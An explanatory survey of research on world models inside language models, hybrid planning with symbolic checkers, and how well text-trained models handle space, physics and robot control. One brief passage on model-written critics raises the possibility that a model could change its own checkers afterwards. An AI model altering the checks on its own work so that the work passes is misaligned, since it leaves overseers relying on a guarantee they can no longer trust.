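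Unreasonable Labs, a startup that combines language models with symbolic reasoning, says its system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet with a structure like a butterfly's wing. A reporter and an editor at the publication Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got a similar design, which looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer. Scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades, so the model may already have had the necessary knowledge.

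Experiments on weak language models can't settle whether a separate world model will remain useful for stronger ones. In *The Mouth Is Not the Brain*, Niimi (2026) trained a small network on the characteristics of smartphone buyers and used it to steer GPT-2, which then predicted real product reviews better than it did alone. Niimi chose an old model because the best current models may already contain world models, which would make it impossible to tell what the added one contributed.

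Defenders of hybrids reply that a checker provides a guarantee, which better training can't. A model that is right 99.9% of the time will still get 1,000 plans wrong in a million, and nothing in its output reliably shows which ones. A checker can confirm that each action in a plan is possible and that the last one reaches the goal, which is usually far easier than finding the plan. Corrêa and colleagues could count Gemini's 245 successes only because they ran such a program on every plan. Longer reasoning doesn't remove the need for a checker. *SafeInferCom* (2026) points out in its work on robots that a model that keeps reasoning may overwrite a plan that was already valid.

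This reply is correct, but the guarantee covers only what the critics can check. In the trip example, they can't detect a rail strike or an expired passport if they have no information about it. Kambhampati and colleagues compare real planning to NASA missions, where each reviewer can at best say that they have no objection. The loop also can't show that a task is impossible, because ten failed attempts may only mean that the model didn't produce a plan that works. Some classical planners can show that a task is impossible by searching every possibility.

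A human programmer doesn't have to write the checker, either. Gundawar and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to write critics for their planning tasks, and after minor corrections these worked as well as the ones supplied with the benchmark. A capable enough model could write most of the larger system itself. The guarantee would depend on whether somebody had checked the critics and whether the model could change them afterwards. It would still cover only questions that a program can answer, such as whether a flight exists. No program can certify in advance that people will buy same-day funeral programmes, which one of the businesses Claude started offered. That business made two sales and lost $503.

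## Whether models trained on text hold an inner model of the world

A hybrid system needs a separate world model only if its language model doesn't already contain a good enough one. Researchers have looked for one in three ways. They read facts from a network's internal activity, they alter that activity to see whether the output changes to match, and they check whether a model's answers could all describe one consistent world.

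### Reading, altering and cross-checking

As a network processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact from them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

p = softmax(Wx)

where x is the list of activations, W is a table of weights fitted to labelled examples, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain the information.

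Recovering a chess position from a network's activations with a probe is weaker evidence of an inner model than it sounds. The list of moves already determines where every piece is, so a powerful enough probe might work out the position by itself. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison. Even then, an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information.

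To test whether a network uses the facts its internal activations encode, researchers alter those activations until they encode a different fact, let the network finish its calculation, and check whether the output fits the new fact. If it does, the altered activations affect the output. But researchers can only test facts they thought to look for, and the network may handle other situations differently.

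Consistency checks, like the bets in the theorem by Richens and colleagues, examine only the model's behavior. If two sets of directions lead to the same street corner, the same turns must be possible afterwards, so a model that allows different turns isn't following a single map. A failed check could mean either that the model has a bad map or that it uses a good one badly.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds which square.

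In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer network on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square players can fill, and its input did not indicate that the squares form a grid. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games. The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers removed all training games that started with one particular move of the four possible openings. The network's error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

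Linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty had error rates of at least 20%. A probe with one extra layer got only 1.7% of squares wrong in the network trained on random games, compared with about 26% in an untrained network.

Li and colleagues then altered the activations so that the probe classified one square differently, for example as black instead of white. For an altered board with ten legal moves, say, they took the network's top ten predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the intervention to 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well on boards that can't arise in legal play, which the network can't have memorised.

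The poor results of the linear probes turned out to come from asking the wrong question. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network labels discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, so the label for a black disc changes every turn. A linear probe for these labels was up to 99.6% accurate. The researchers could also flip a disc by simple addition:

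x′ = x + αv

Here v is the direction that represents "mine" or "yours", and α sets the size of the change. This change left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the earlier, more complicated method.

The network seems to combine an internal board with shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, it often settled on the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board could first be read. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares remain empty. Altering the internal board still changed the predictions late in the game.

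Othello-GPT showed that training on next-token prediction can produce a world model, meaning an internal state that determines the predictions. But the world of Othello is tiny, its rules never change, and the moves determine the board completely, whereas ordinary text leaves out much more about the world it describes.

### A map of the world in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world in Llama-2, a family of models from Meta with up to 70 billion weights. They used versions that had only been pretrained, so their results are fairly direct evidence about what models can learn from text. They fed in the names of almost 40,000 places, such as "Caspian Sea", and trained a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude.

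For the largest model, the probe's predictions on places it had not been trained on accounted for 91% of the variation in position worldwide and 86% within the United States, but only 36% within New York City. Similar probes accounted for 84% of the variation in the death dates of historical figures and 75% in the publication dates of news headlines.

A probe can make a network's representation look more like a map than it is. If the network represented only which country a place is in, the probe could still learn where each country lies and put every Peruvian town in the middle of Peru. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training. For each town, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to the town's true location than the town's own predicted location was. This share rose from 7% to 16% when the town's country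 was left out, while random guessing would give 50%. The probe tended to put the left-out countries in roughly the right direction but not the right spot. They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into ours.

Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons that responded to place or time. In the smallest model, setting one "time neuron" to different values changed which decade the model predicted for a song, film or book. This shows that the model uses at least some of the information. But the map of place and time is static and doesn't represent causes, so they call it only an ingredient of a world model.

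### Inside larger models

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) traced calculations inside a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a representation of Texas before answering "Austin". After the researchers replaced this with the representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento". It was evidently combining two facts, not just retrieving a stored link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers estimated that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

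Later that year, a team that included Gurnee studied how the same model decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The network keeps a running count of the characters in the line and compares it with the width, although its input doesn't include the length of each token. The count is closer to a world model in the strict sense than a map is, because it changes with each token. The team also found character sequences that disrupted the count. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Haiku well beyond text prediction, so neither study isolates what text contributed.

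### Manhattan with detours

Legal moves in a game can be very poor evidence of an inner model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions.

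Their alternative looks at everything a model would allow from then on. Write L(s) for the set of continuations that it accepts after a sequence s. If the model has the right states and transitions, then

L(s₁) = L(s₂) when s₁ and s₂ lead to the same state

L(s₁) ≠ L(s₂) when they lead to different states

The researchers turned records of Manhattan taxi rides into turn-by-turn directions on a map with 4,580 intersections and trained new networks on them. Some training routes were the shortest possible, some were the shortest after random changes to the street lengths, which stood in for traffic, and some wandered at random. In the last two columns, a perfect model would score 1:

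| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current intersection | Treats same place alike | Tells different places apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The legal-move figures are rounded, and no network made only legal moves. The network trained on the shortest routes also found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of locations. A probe could usually identify the current location from the network's internal state, but the network still didn't treat two routes to the same corner alike.

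The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it had ranked lowest. Without detours, the network trained on the shortest routes produced a valid route 99% of the time. This fell to 66% when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced and to 6% when the chance was 10%. The network trained on random routes still succeeded 93% of the time when the chance was 50%.

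So the training data explain much of the failure. A network trained only on the shortest routes has no examples of a driver recovering from a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern when they retested Li's Othello networks. The one trained on random games passed their tests, but the one trained on championship games failed them and couldn't handle forced moves. Even training on random routes didn't produce a correct map. When the researchers reconstructed a street plan from the directions given by the network trained on those routes, it contained impossible streets and flyovers that don't exist. Adding errors to correct directions at the network's error rate distorted the map much less.

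A 2024 study tested language models on puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the arrangement. When the clues were incomplete, it scored only 0.21 on a measure of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike. A model can therefore answer the usual questions perfectly and still have an inconsistent picture of the situation.

Part of the problem may be that next-token training teaches a model to predict only one step ahead. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained networks to predict several future tokens at once, which makes the internal states of routes with the same future more similar. This training can also teach a network connections that don't exist. When a simple model was trained only on the paths A–C–E and B–D–E, learning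 to predict two steps ahead strengthened a link from A to D, because C and D both lead to E. Zhong and colleagues added a penalty that ties each prediction to the internal states the network actually passes through. On street networks, the average similarity between internal states for the same position and goal rose from 0.22 to 0.38, where 1 would mean they point in the same direction. They report that the new method also handled disturbances on the Manhattan routes better.

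### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit, and Isaac Newton later explained the shape with a force:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on planetary positions from 10 million simulated solar systems to see whether it would get from Kepler to Newton. Its predictions of the next position were almost perfect, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation. The researchers then trained it further on a small sample of true forces, reasoning that a network with Newton's mechanics inside it would need only a few examples. It predicted forces badly. They searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including

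F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

A simple method that received the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law from the same data.

However, the simulated planets didn't pull on one another, so each moved in a perfect ellipse around its sun. Kepler's rules predict such orbits exactly, so nothing in training required the network to learn more than those rules. Prediction could still lead to a deeper explanation in other cases, but the experiment shows that a network can predict very well without learning one, which is a serious problem for anyone hoping to extract new science from a predictor.

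In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. The original experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the network started with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. The network needed to measure distances to calculate gravity, but even after training, its token representations distorted space, turning a circular orbit into four fuzzy clouds.

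Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed a representation of gravitational force. Newton's law explains why this helps. For a short time step h,

r(t + h) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − h) − h² GM r(t) / |r(t)|³

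where r is the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. The last term is the effect of the sun's pull, so two positions are enough for a network that can calculate it. A network that sees a long stretch of the orbit can continue the ellipse instead. But Liu and colleagues chose the short window because they already knew the form of Newton's law, which is a hint that nobody could give for an undiscovered one.

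Vafa and colleagues also gave three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and asked for the other 440 forces. Most of the answers were poor, although models like these can recite Newton's law. The prompt described a planet orbiting a sun but didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models may have failed to recognise which law to apply. The test also covered only five solar systems.

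Their new results on Othello are harder to interpret. They trained networks on small sets of invented labels for Othello boards and checked whether each network gave the same label to the same board. By this measure, pretraining on Othello games didn't help a transformer, the type of network that most language models use. The pretrained transformer tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves. But on the more natural task of judging which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer without pretraining. It had clearly learned something useful about the board that the consistency measure didn't detect.

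### Facts that work in one direction

The reversal curse is a simpler kind of inconsistency. Lukas Berglund and colleagues, who named it in 2023, trained language models on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as that a certain person was the composer of a certain piece. When asked who composed the piece, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. The researchers also asked GPT-4 about many celebrities and their parents, such as who Tom Cruise's mother is and who her son is. GPT-4 named the parent 79% of the time when given the celebrity. It named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent, whereas a database of parents and children would answer both kinds of question equally well.

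The reversal curse affects facts stored in the weights. If "A is B" appears in the context window, models can usually reverse it. To identify an actor from his mother's name, a newer model can list famous actors and recall their mothers, or search the web, but neither method changes how its weights store the fact. Models can also combine scattered facts surprisingly well. In a 2024 study by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, a model learned only the distances from an unnamed city to various known ones, then identified the city as Paris and answered questions about it.

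Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, including Vafa, reported in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that models defined concepts correctly about 94% of the time but often failed to apply them. GPT-4o, for example, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. People who can explain a rhyme scheme that well rarely make this mistake, so a test designed for people can overestimate a model's understanding. The tested models are from 2024 and early 2025, and their error rates probably don't apply to current models, which can check a draft before they answer.

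### What one pass can't track

Othello-GPT can't update its internal representation of the board one move at a time. A transformer processes all the tokens it has received in parallel through a fixed number of layers, and a later layer can't send its results back to an earlier one. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating move by move through a full 60-move game would take 60 layers, and this network has eight.

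Some changes allow a shortcut. To find out whether a light is on after 1,000 flips of a switch, the network only has to work out whether the number of flips is odd or even. Other changes have to be combined in order. Suppose five books stand on a shelf and someone swaps pairs of them 64 times. The network can combine consecutive swaps in pairs, giving 32 rearrangements, then combine those into 16, and so on, reaching the final order in six rounds. With 1,024 swaps it needs ten. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, while the number of layers stays fixed. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can work out the final order for every number of swaps in a single pass.

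As with the coin and the cups, writing down each intermediate result removes the limit, because the text goes back into the model at the first layer and the next pass has only one more swap to apply. But this takes more time, and mistakes carry forward. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting 1,000 steps right in a row.

Failure in a single pass is therefore weak evidence about models that reason before they answer. Reasoning in writing also makes their inner models harder to study, because part of the state is in the text, where a probe of the activations from one pass may miss it.

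### Predicting what a text world does next

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested language models directly as world models in *From Word to World*. The model reads the history of an interaction and the next action, such as "open drawer 2", and must predict the environment's reply and whether the task has succeeded. The five environments simulate household chores (ALFWorld), school science (SciWorld), a text adventure (TextWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and calls to software tools (StableToolBench). The table gives the percentage of predictions that matched exactly:

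| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 65 | 77 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld | 57 | 73 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld | 18 | 49 | 71 |
| WebShop | 59 | 57 | 79 |
| StableToolBench | 0 | 0 | 49 |

Exact matching counts a correct prediction as wrong if it uses different words. Three examples show the model how the environment phrases its replies, which probably explains much of the improvement they bring. The smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, had trained on 40,000 recorded interactions for each of the first three environments and more for the other two. It also received a full description of the scene at the start of the chores and science tasks, including things the acting agent couldn't see. These results show how well a language model can learn a world from examples of its behaviour, which is different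 from having already learned it from ordinary text.

Small errors could still ruin a long simulation. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore let agents complete whole tasks inside the trained model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. For the chores, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as agents working there directly. For shopping, where the model had to invent search results, the figure was 67%. When the shopping simulation began with real search results, the figure for GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

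### How far the inner models reach

Accuracy depended heavily on whether the training data covered the situations that came up later. The chores model worked well in new layouts and even new types of room, so it hadn't just memorised floor plans. Agents that behaved differently from those in the training data were harder to model. A science model trained only on GPT-4o's actions was unreliable for a weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini, whose replayed actions succeeded only 49% as often as its ordinary attempts. Training on the same amount of data from four different agents raised this to 81%, although GPT-4o-mini wasn't one of the four. The taxi and Othello networks had the same weakness, since data from experts contain few examples of what happens after a mistake.

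Ordinary text covers far more situations than any of these datasets, but unevenly. Llama-2's map was good for the world and poor for New York City, where most of the places were obscure. A model is likely to be least accurate about places and events that few people have written about, and readers won't be able to tell this from how fluently it writes.

An imperfect inner model can still be useful. Agents can't undo a purchase in the shopping environment, so Li, Wang and colleagues let them simulate the checkout first and go ahead only if the model predicted success. With up to two simulations per task, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, while GPT-5's rose only from 51% to 53%. Allowing 50 simulations helped most agents less than allowing a few, possibly because repeated checking led them into situations the model had not been trained on.

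*LLMs and World Models, Part 1* uses a scale that Mitchell borrowed from Andreas. It compares the geographical representations to maps and a model's ability to track who is doing what in a story to an orrery, and finds little evidence of detailed causal simulators. The model trained on household chores goes further than an orrery, because it predicts the effects of actions in new rooms. But programmers wrote the rules of that world, and the model was trained on tens of thousands of examples of those rules at work. For the open world, the evidence supports a less reliable collection of many partial models, which predict a few steps well and need frequent correction from real observations.

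## How much of the physical world text can convey

People write down only part of what they know about the physical world, which limits the inner model that a network can learn from text. They state some facts outright, such as the boiling point of water, and leave others for the reader to infer. If a glass slips off the counter in a story and Maria fetches the broom, a reader can work out that the glass broke. There are also things that almost nobody writes down, such as how far the side of a paper cup gives way before the coffee spills over the rim.

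*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) describes text as a lossy record of the world, because many different situations can produce the same sentence. "She put the cup on the table" is true wherever on the table the cup is, and more sentences like it won't reveal where this particular cup is. That rarely matters in conversation, but a robot reaching for the cup may need its position to within a centimetre.

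Writers also tend to leave out whatever is too obvious to mention, which researchers call reporting bias. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme showed in 2013 that "murdered" occurs far more often in a huge body of text than "breathed" or "blinked". A writer is also more likely to mention a banana's colour if the banana is green. Cory Paik and colleagues tested the effect on language models in *The World of an Octopus* (2021), using people's judgements of the colours of 521 common objects. The models' answers were closer to the misleading frequencies in text than to people's judgements, and models also trained on images were less affected.

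Even a complete description of a game's rules may not be enough for a language model to play it well. Alaswad and colleagues invented a game and specified all its rules in English. Language models that played from the text won about 11% of their games, while agents trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator built from the same rules won about 79%. Only the agents had practised, though, so this is better evidence for the value of practice than for a limit on what text can convey.

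### Colours and directions

Early studies of text-only models found that they had learned how some physical properties relate to one another. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the vectors that models such as BERT give to colour words with a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see. For each pair of colours i and j, they had one distance from the text model and one from the colour space, and could calculate how well the two agreed:

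agreement = corr(d_text(i, j), d_colour(i, j))

The agreement is higher if the model puts "orange" closer to "red" than to "blue". The agreement was significant, and it was stronger for warm colours than for cool ones.

A year later, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a model could connect such a structure to something outside ordinary prose. They gave GPT-3 a few small grids of numbers, each with a 1 marking a position and labelled with a word such as "left". The largest version could then often label new grids, including some that called for a related word missing from the examples, such as "right", while smaller models struggled.

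Colour and direction are relatively easy to convey in text because a few relations organise each subject. Someone who knows that east is opposite west, and that north is a quarter turn from both, needs only one or two examples to place all four directions. Without any example, a mirror image of the compass would fit those relations equally well. Text can therefore supply most of the structure and still leave out which word goes with which actual direction, which a robot needs to know to turn the right way. Harnad's solution to the grounding problem was similar in that it tied a few words to the senses and used definitions for the rest.

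### Ratings of 4,442 words

Qihui Xu and colleagues made a much broader comparison in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, asking language models to rate 4,442 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales measured feelings and general impressions, such as how pleasant a thing is or how easy it is to picture. Others measured how much people experience a thing through senses such as smell or touch, or through movement, such as using a hand or foot. The human ratings came from 829 people in one set and about 3,500 in another. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, all now several generations old.

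The models' ratings agreed most with people's on the scales that didn't involve the senses or movement, less on the sensory scales, and least on the movement scales. Models trained on images came closer to people on the scales related to vision. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), suggests that a system might be able to acquire human-like concepts with only partial access to the human senses.

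GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more ways than its training on images, so comparing the two doesn't isolate what the images contributed. Both models might also have seen the published ratings in training. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) avoids both problems by fitting a simple formula that predicts the human ratings from an older kind of word vector, trained only on text.

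Ratings are also limited evidence of what a model knows or can do. A model could underestimate how strongly people associate "kettle" with their hands and still know that a full kettle is heavy, and getting every rating right wouldn't show that it could lift one. Nor does agreement on ratings guarantee agreement on other tests of the same concepts. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) used 21 models to repeat two experiments in which participants list the properties that a word brings to mind. The models' answers for abstract concepts differed from people's by a large and consistent margin, although Xu's results might suggest a close match. Two of Google's Gemma 3 models did contain internal features related to the senses, inner states and social life, so a lack of such representations probably isn't the whole explanation.

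### Visual abilities acquired before any image

A language model trained only on text can learn to use images surprisingly quickly. Developers connect it to a vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into vectors, and train a small adapter to convert these into vectors the language model can use. Jack Merullo and colleagues showed in 2022 how simple the adapter can be. They left both networks unchanged and trained only a linear map:

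z = Wv + b

Here v is the encoder's vector, z is the input to the language model, and W and b are fitted numbers. The language model could then describe pictures. When the encoder had been trained without any language, the system could convey that an animal was large, but it was worse at conveying whether the animal was a hippo or an elephant.

Junlin Han and colleagues investigated where this readiness comes from in *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025). They trained language models of five sizes on different mixtures of text, then connected each model to a vision encoder, trained the model on images and tested it on visual tasks. They ran more than 100 experiments and used 500,000 hours of processor time.

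They found that perception and visual reasoning depend on different kinds of text. Visual reasoning improved steadily as the models were trained on more code, mathematics and academic writing, which contain few descriptions of how things look. Perception came from varied text, and depended more than reasoning did on the vision encoder and the later training on images. Text that describes the visual world was essential, but a small amount gave most of the benefit.

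This is strong evidence that some of what a model needs for vision isn't specifically visual. For example, a model that has learned from program code to keep track of nested objects may be able to apply the same skill to boxes inside boxes. A multimodal model's success on a visual puzzle may therefore depend a good deal on what it learned from text. But the model can't learn from code which boxes are in a given photograph, so it needs the image encoder for that information.

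### Do text and images lead to the same place?

If a linear map is enough to connect two networks, they may already have learned much the same thing. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks become larger and more capable, they converge on a shared representation of reality, even when trained on different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after the prisoners in Plato's cave who see only the shadows of things. In this comparison, a photograph and its caption are like different shadows of the same event.

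To test it, they took about a thousand pictures with captions. For each pair i, they found the k pictures that a vision model placed closest to picture i and the k captions that a language model placed closest to caption i, and measured the overlap:

mᵢ = |N_vision(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

The score is the average of mᵢ over all the pairs. Better language models agreed more closely with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten (k = 10). Two unrelated networks would share about 0.1 neighbours out of ten, so the agreement is far above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining disagreement was noise or a real difference.

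They also acknowledged a gap in their theoretical argument. The argument shows that certain learners will end up with the same similarities if each kind of data preserves everything about the underlying event, but a caption such as "a dog on a beach" leaves out the dog's posture and the height of the waves.

Two recent papers have weakened the evidence that text and image models come to represent the world in similar ways. Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that some common measures of similarity rise simply because networks get larger. After correcting for this, they found that text and image models still tended to place the same items close together, but the apparent convergence of their overall structure largely disappeared. Sophia Koepke and colleagues, in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), found that even the overlap in neighbours drops substantially when the test uses millions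 of examples instead of a thousand. A thousand pictures might include ten of dogs, so two networks can match just by grouping dogs together. A million might include ten thousand, and then the ten pictures closest to any one dog depend on breed, pose and background. Text and image models seem to share a coarse classification of the world, but to differ in the details that a caption usually omits.

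### Tests with video

A model that can process images can still have a poor sense of space. In December 2024, Jihan Yang and colleagues published VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos filmed while moving through rooms. People scored 79% and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 45%. The gap was widest on questions about how objects were arranged, which people answered almost perfectly, and much narrower on estimates of sizes and distances. Prompting the models to reason in words didn't help, but having them first map the room improved their judgements of distance, so part of the difficulty was combining separate views.

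Researchers at Meta and elsewhere released MVPBench in June 2025, designing it to prevent shortcuts. It asks the same question about two almost identical videos that have different correct answers. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so guessing between two options succeeds 25% of the time, and always giving the same answer scores zero. People scored 92.9%, while the best model tested scored 40.2%.

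These scores are from 2024 and 2025 and probably underestimate current models by a wide margin. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes a jump in spatial reasoning with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra could build a three-dimensional model of a car transmission in design software. An OpenAI employee then connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, and its fifth attempt was remarkably good.

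### Language models in control of robots

A robot arm is a good test of what text can contribute, because some of the necessary knowledge is in any robotics textbook. Take an arm with two rigid segments of lengths l₁ and l₂ that moves in a flat plane. To put its hand at the point (x, y), measured from the shoulder, it has to bend its elbow by an angle θ that satisfies

cos θ = (x² + y² − l₁² − l₂²) / (2 l₁ l₂)

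If both segments of the arm are 30 centimetres long and the cup is 42 centimetres from the shoulder, the elbow has to bend by about 90 degrees. A language model can write a program that does this calculation, but the program still needs a camera to find the cup's position, and the formula doesn't give the force needed to grip it. Even a one-degree error at the shoulder moves the hand of an outstretched 60-centimetre arm by about a centimetre.

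Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports the company's November 2026 test of how well current models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models worked in harnesses designed for coding. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and programs it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

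GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every episode of three tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. It succeeded in 31 of 70 episodes on the other seven tasks, which included carrying a box to a shelf, moving a chess piece to deliver checkmate, watering plants and pouring water through a coffee dripper.

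Every model tested walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But in 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Cloth is hard to handle partly because its shape is hard to describe. Six numbers give the position and orientation of a rigid box, but a crumpled shirt can take a practically unlimited number of shapes, and each touch changes its shape.

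Tests on real robots show a similar pattern. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged a 41.2% success rate in November, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed. XDOF had recorded 143 failed attempts at the T-shirt task. Other tasks, such as pulling a towel to bring a distant toy within reach or tilting a tray to roll a ball into a bowl, required some physical insight.

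How well a language model controls a robot depends partly on the software between the model and the motors. In Anthropic's tests, models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. In these tasks, the language model decides where to go and what to pick up, while the controller handles skills such as balance, so a score for the whole system overstates what the language model knows about movement.

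Even so, general-purpose models have overtaken many specialised ones. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its index of robot control, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. On five benchmarks that the company has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes in at least 80% of attempts rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Playground calculates that, if this pace continued, the best system would complete 90% of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and the company notes that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

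This progress is evidence that a system built around a language model can learn to act in the physical world. It doesn't show that text alone was enough, because these models also trained on images and practised by reinforcement learning. Speed may be a harder problem to solve than knowledge. The MIT essay *Robot-Use Agents* points out that language models pause to think between commands and may be less reliable than established robotic systems. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, so a model that thinks for several seconds won't catch it, however well it understands how things fall.

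### What robot data adds

A vision-language-action model tries to remove that delay by producing movements directly from camera images and an instruction. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced Google DeepMind's latest one on November 10. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks, and 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese report on the release, gives some of the success rates:

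| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Serve pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

The best-known result came from active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while a second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the workflow. Together they succeeded 96% of the time.

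凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long they lasted or how fast the line was moving. If 96% is the success rate for each part and errors are independent, a robot would fill a container of 20 parts without a mistake only about 44% of the time (0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44). That is impressive for a proof of concept but not good enough for a production line unless somebody checks the containers.

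The robots needed further training for this job. Jeff Cardenas, chief executive of Apptronik, which makes them, said that a few weeks of training had improved their performance significantly, and that it fell only slightly when they moved to the real line. Developers combined demonstrations on real robots with simulated practice. Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, helped to produce physical experience that text could not have provided. It used images of real scenes to generate thousands of variations for the robot model to practise on, and analysed videos of failed attempts to identify possible causes.

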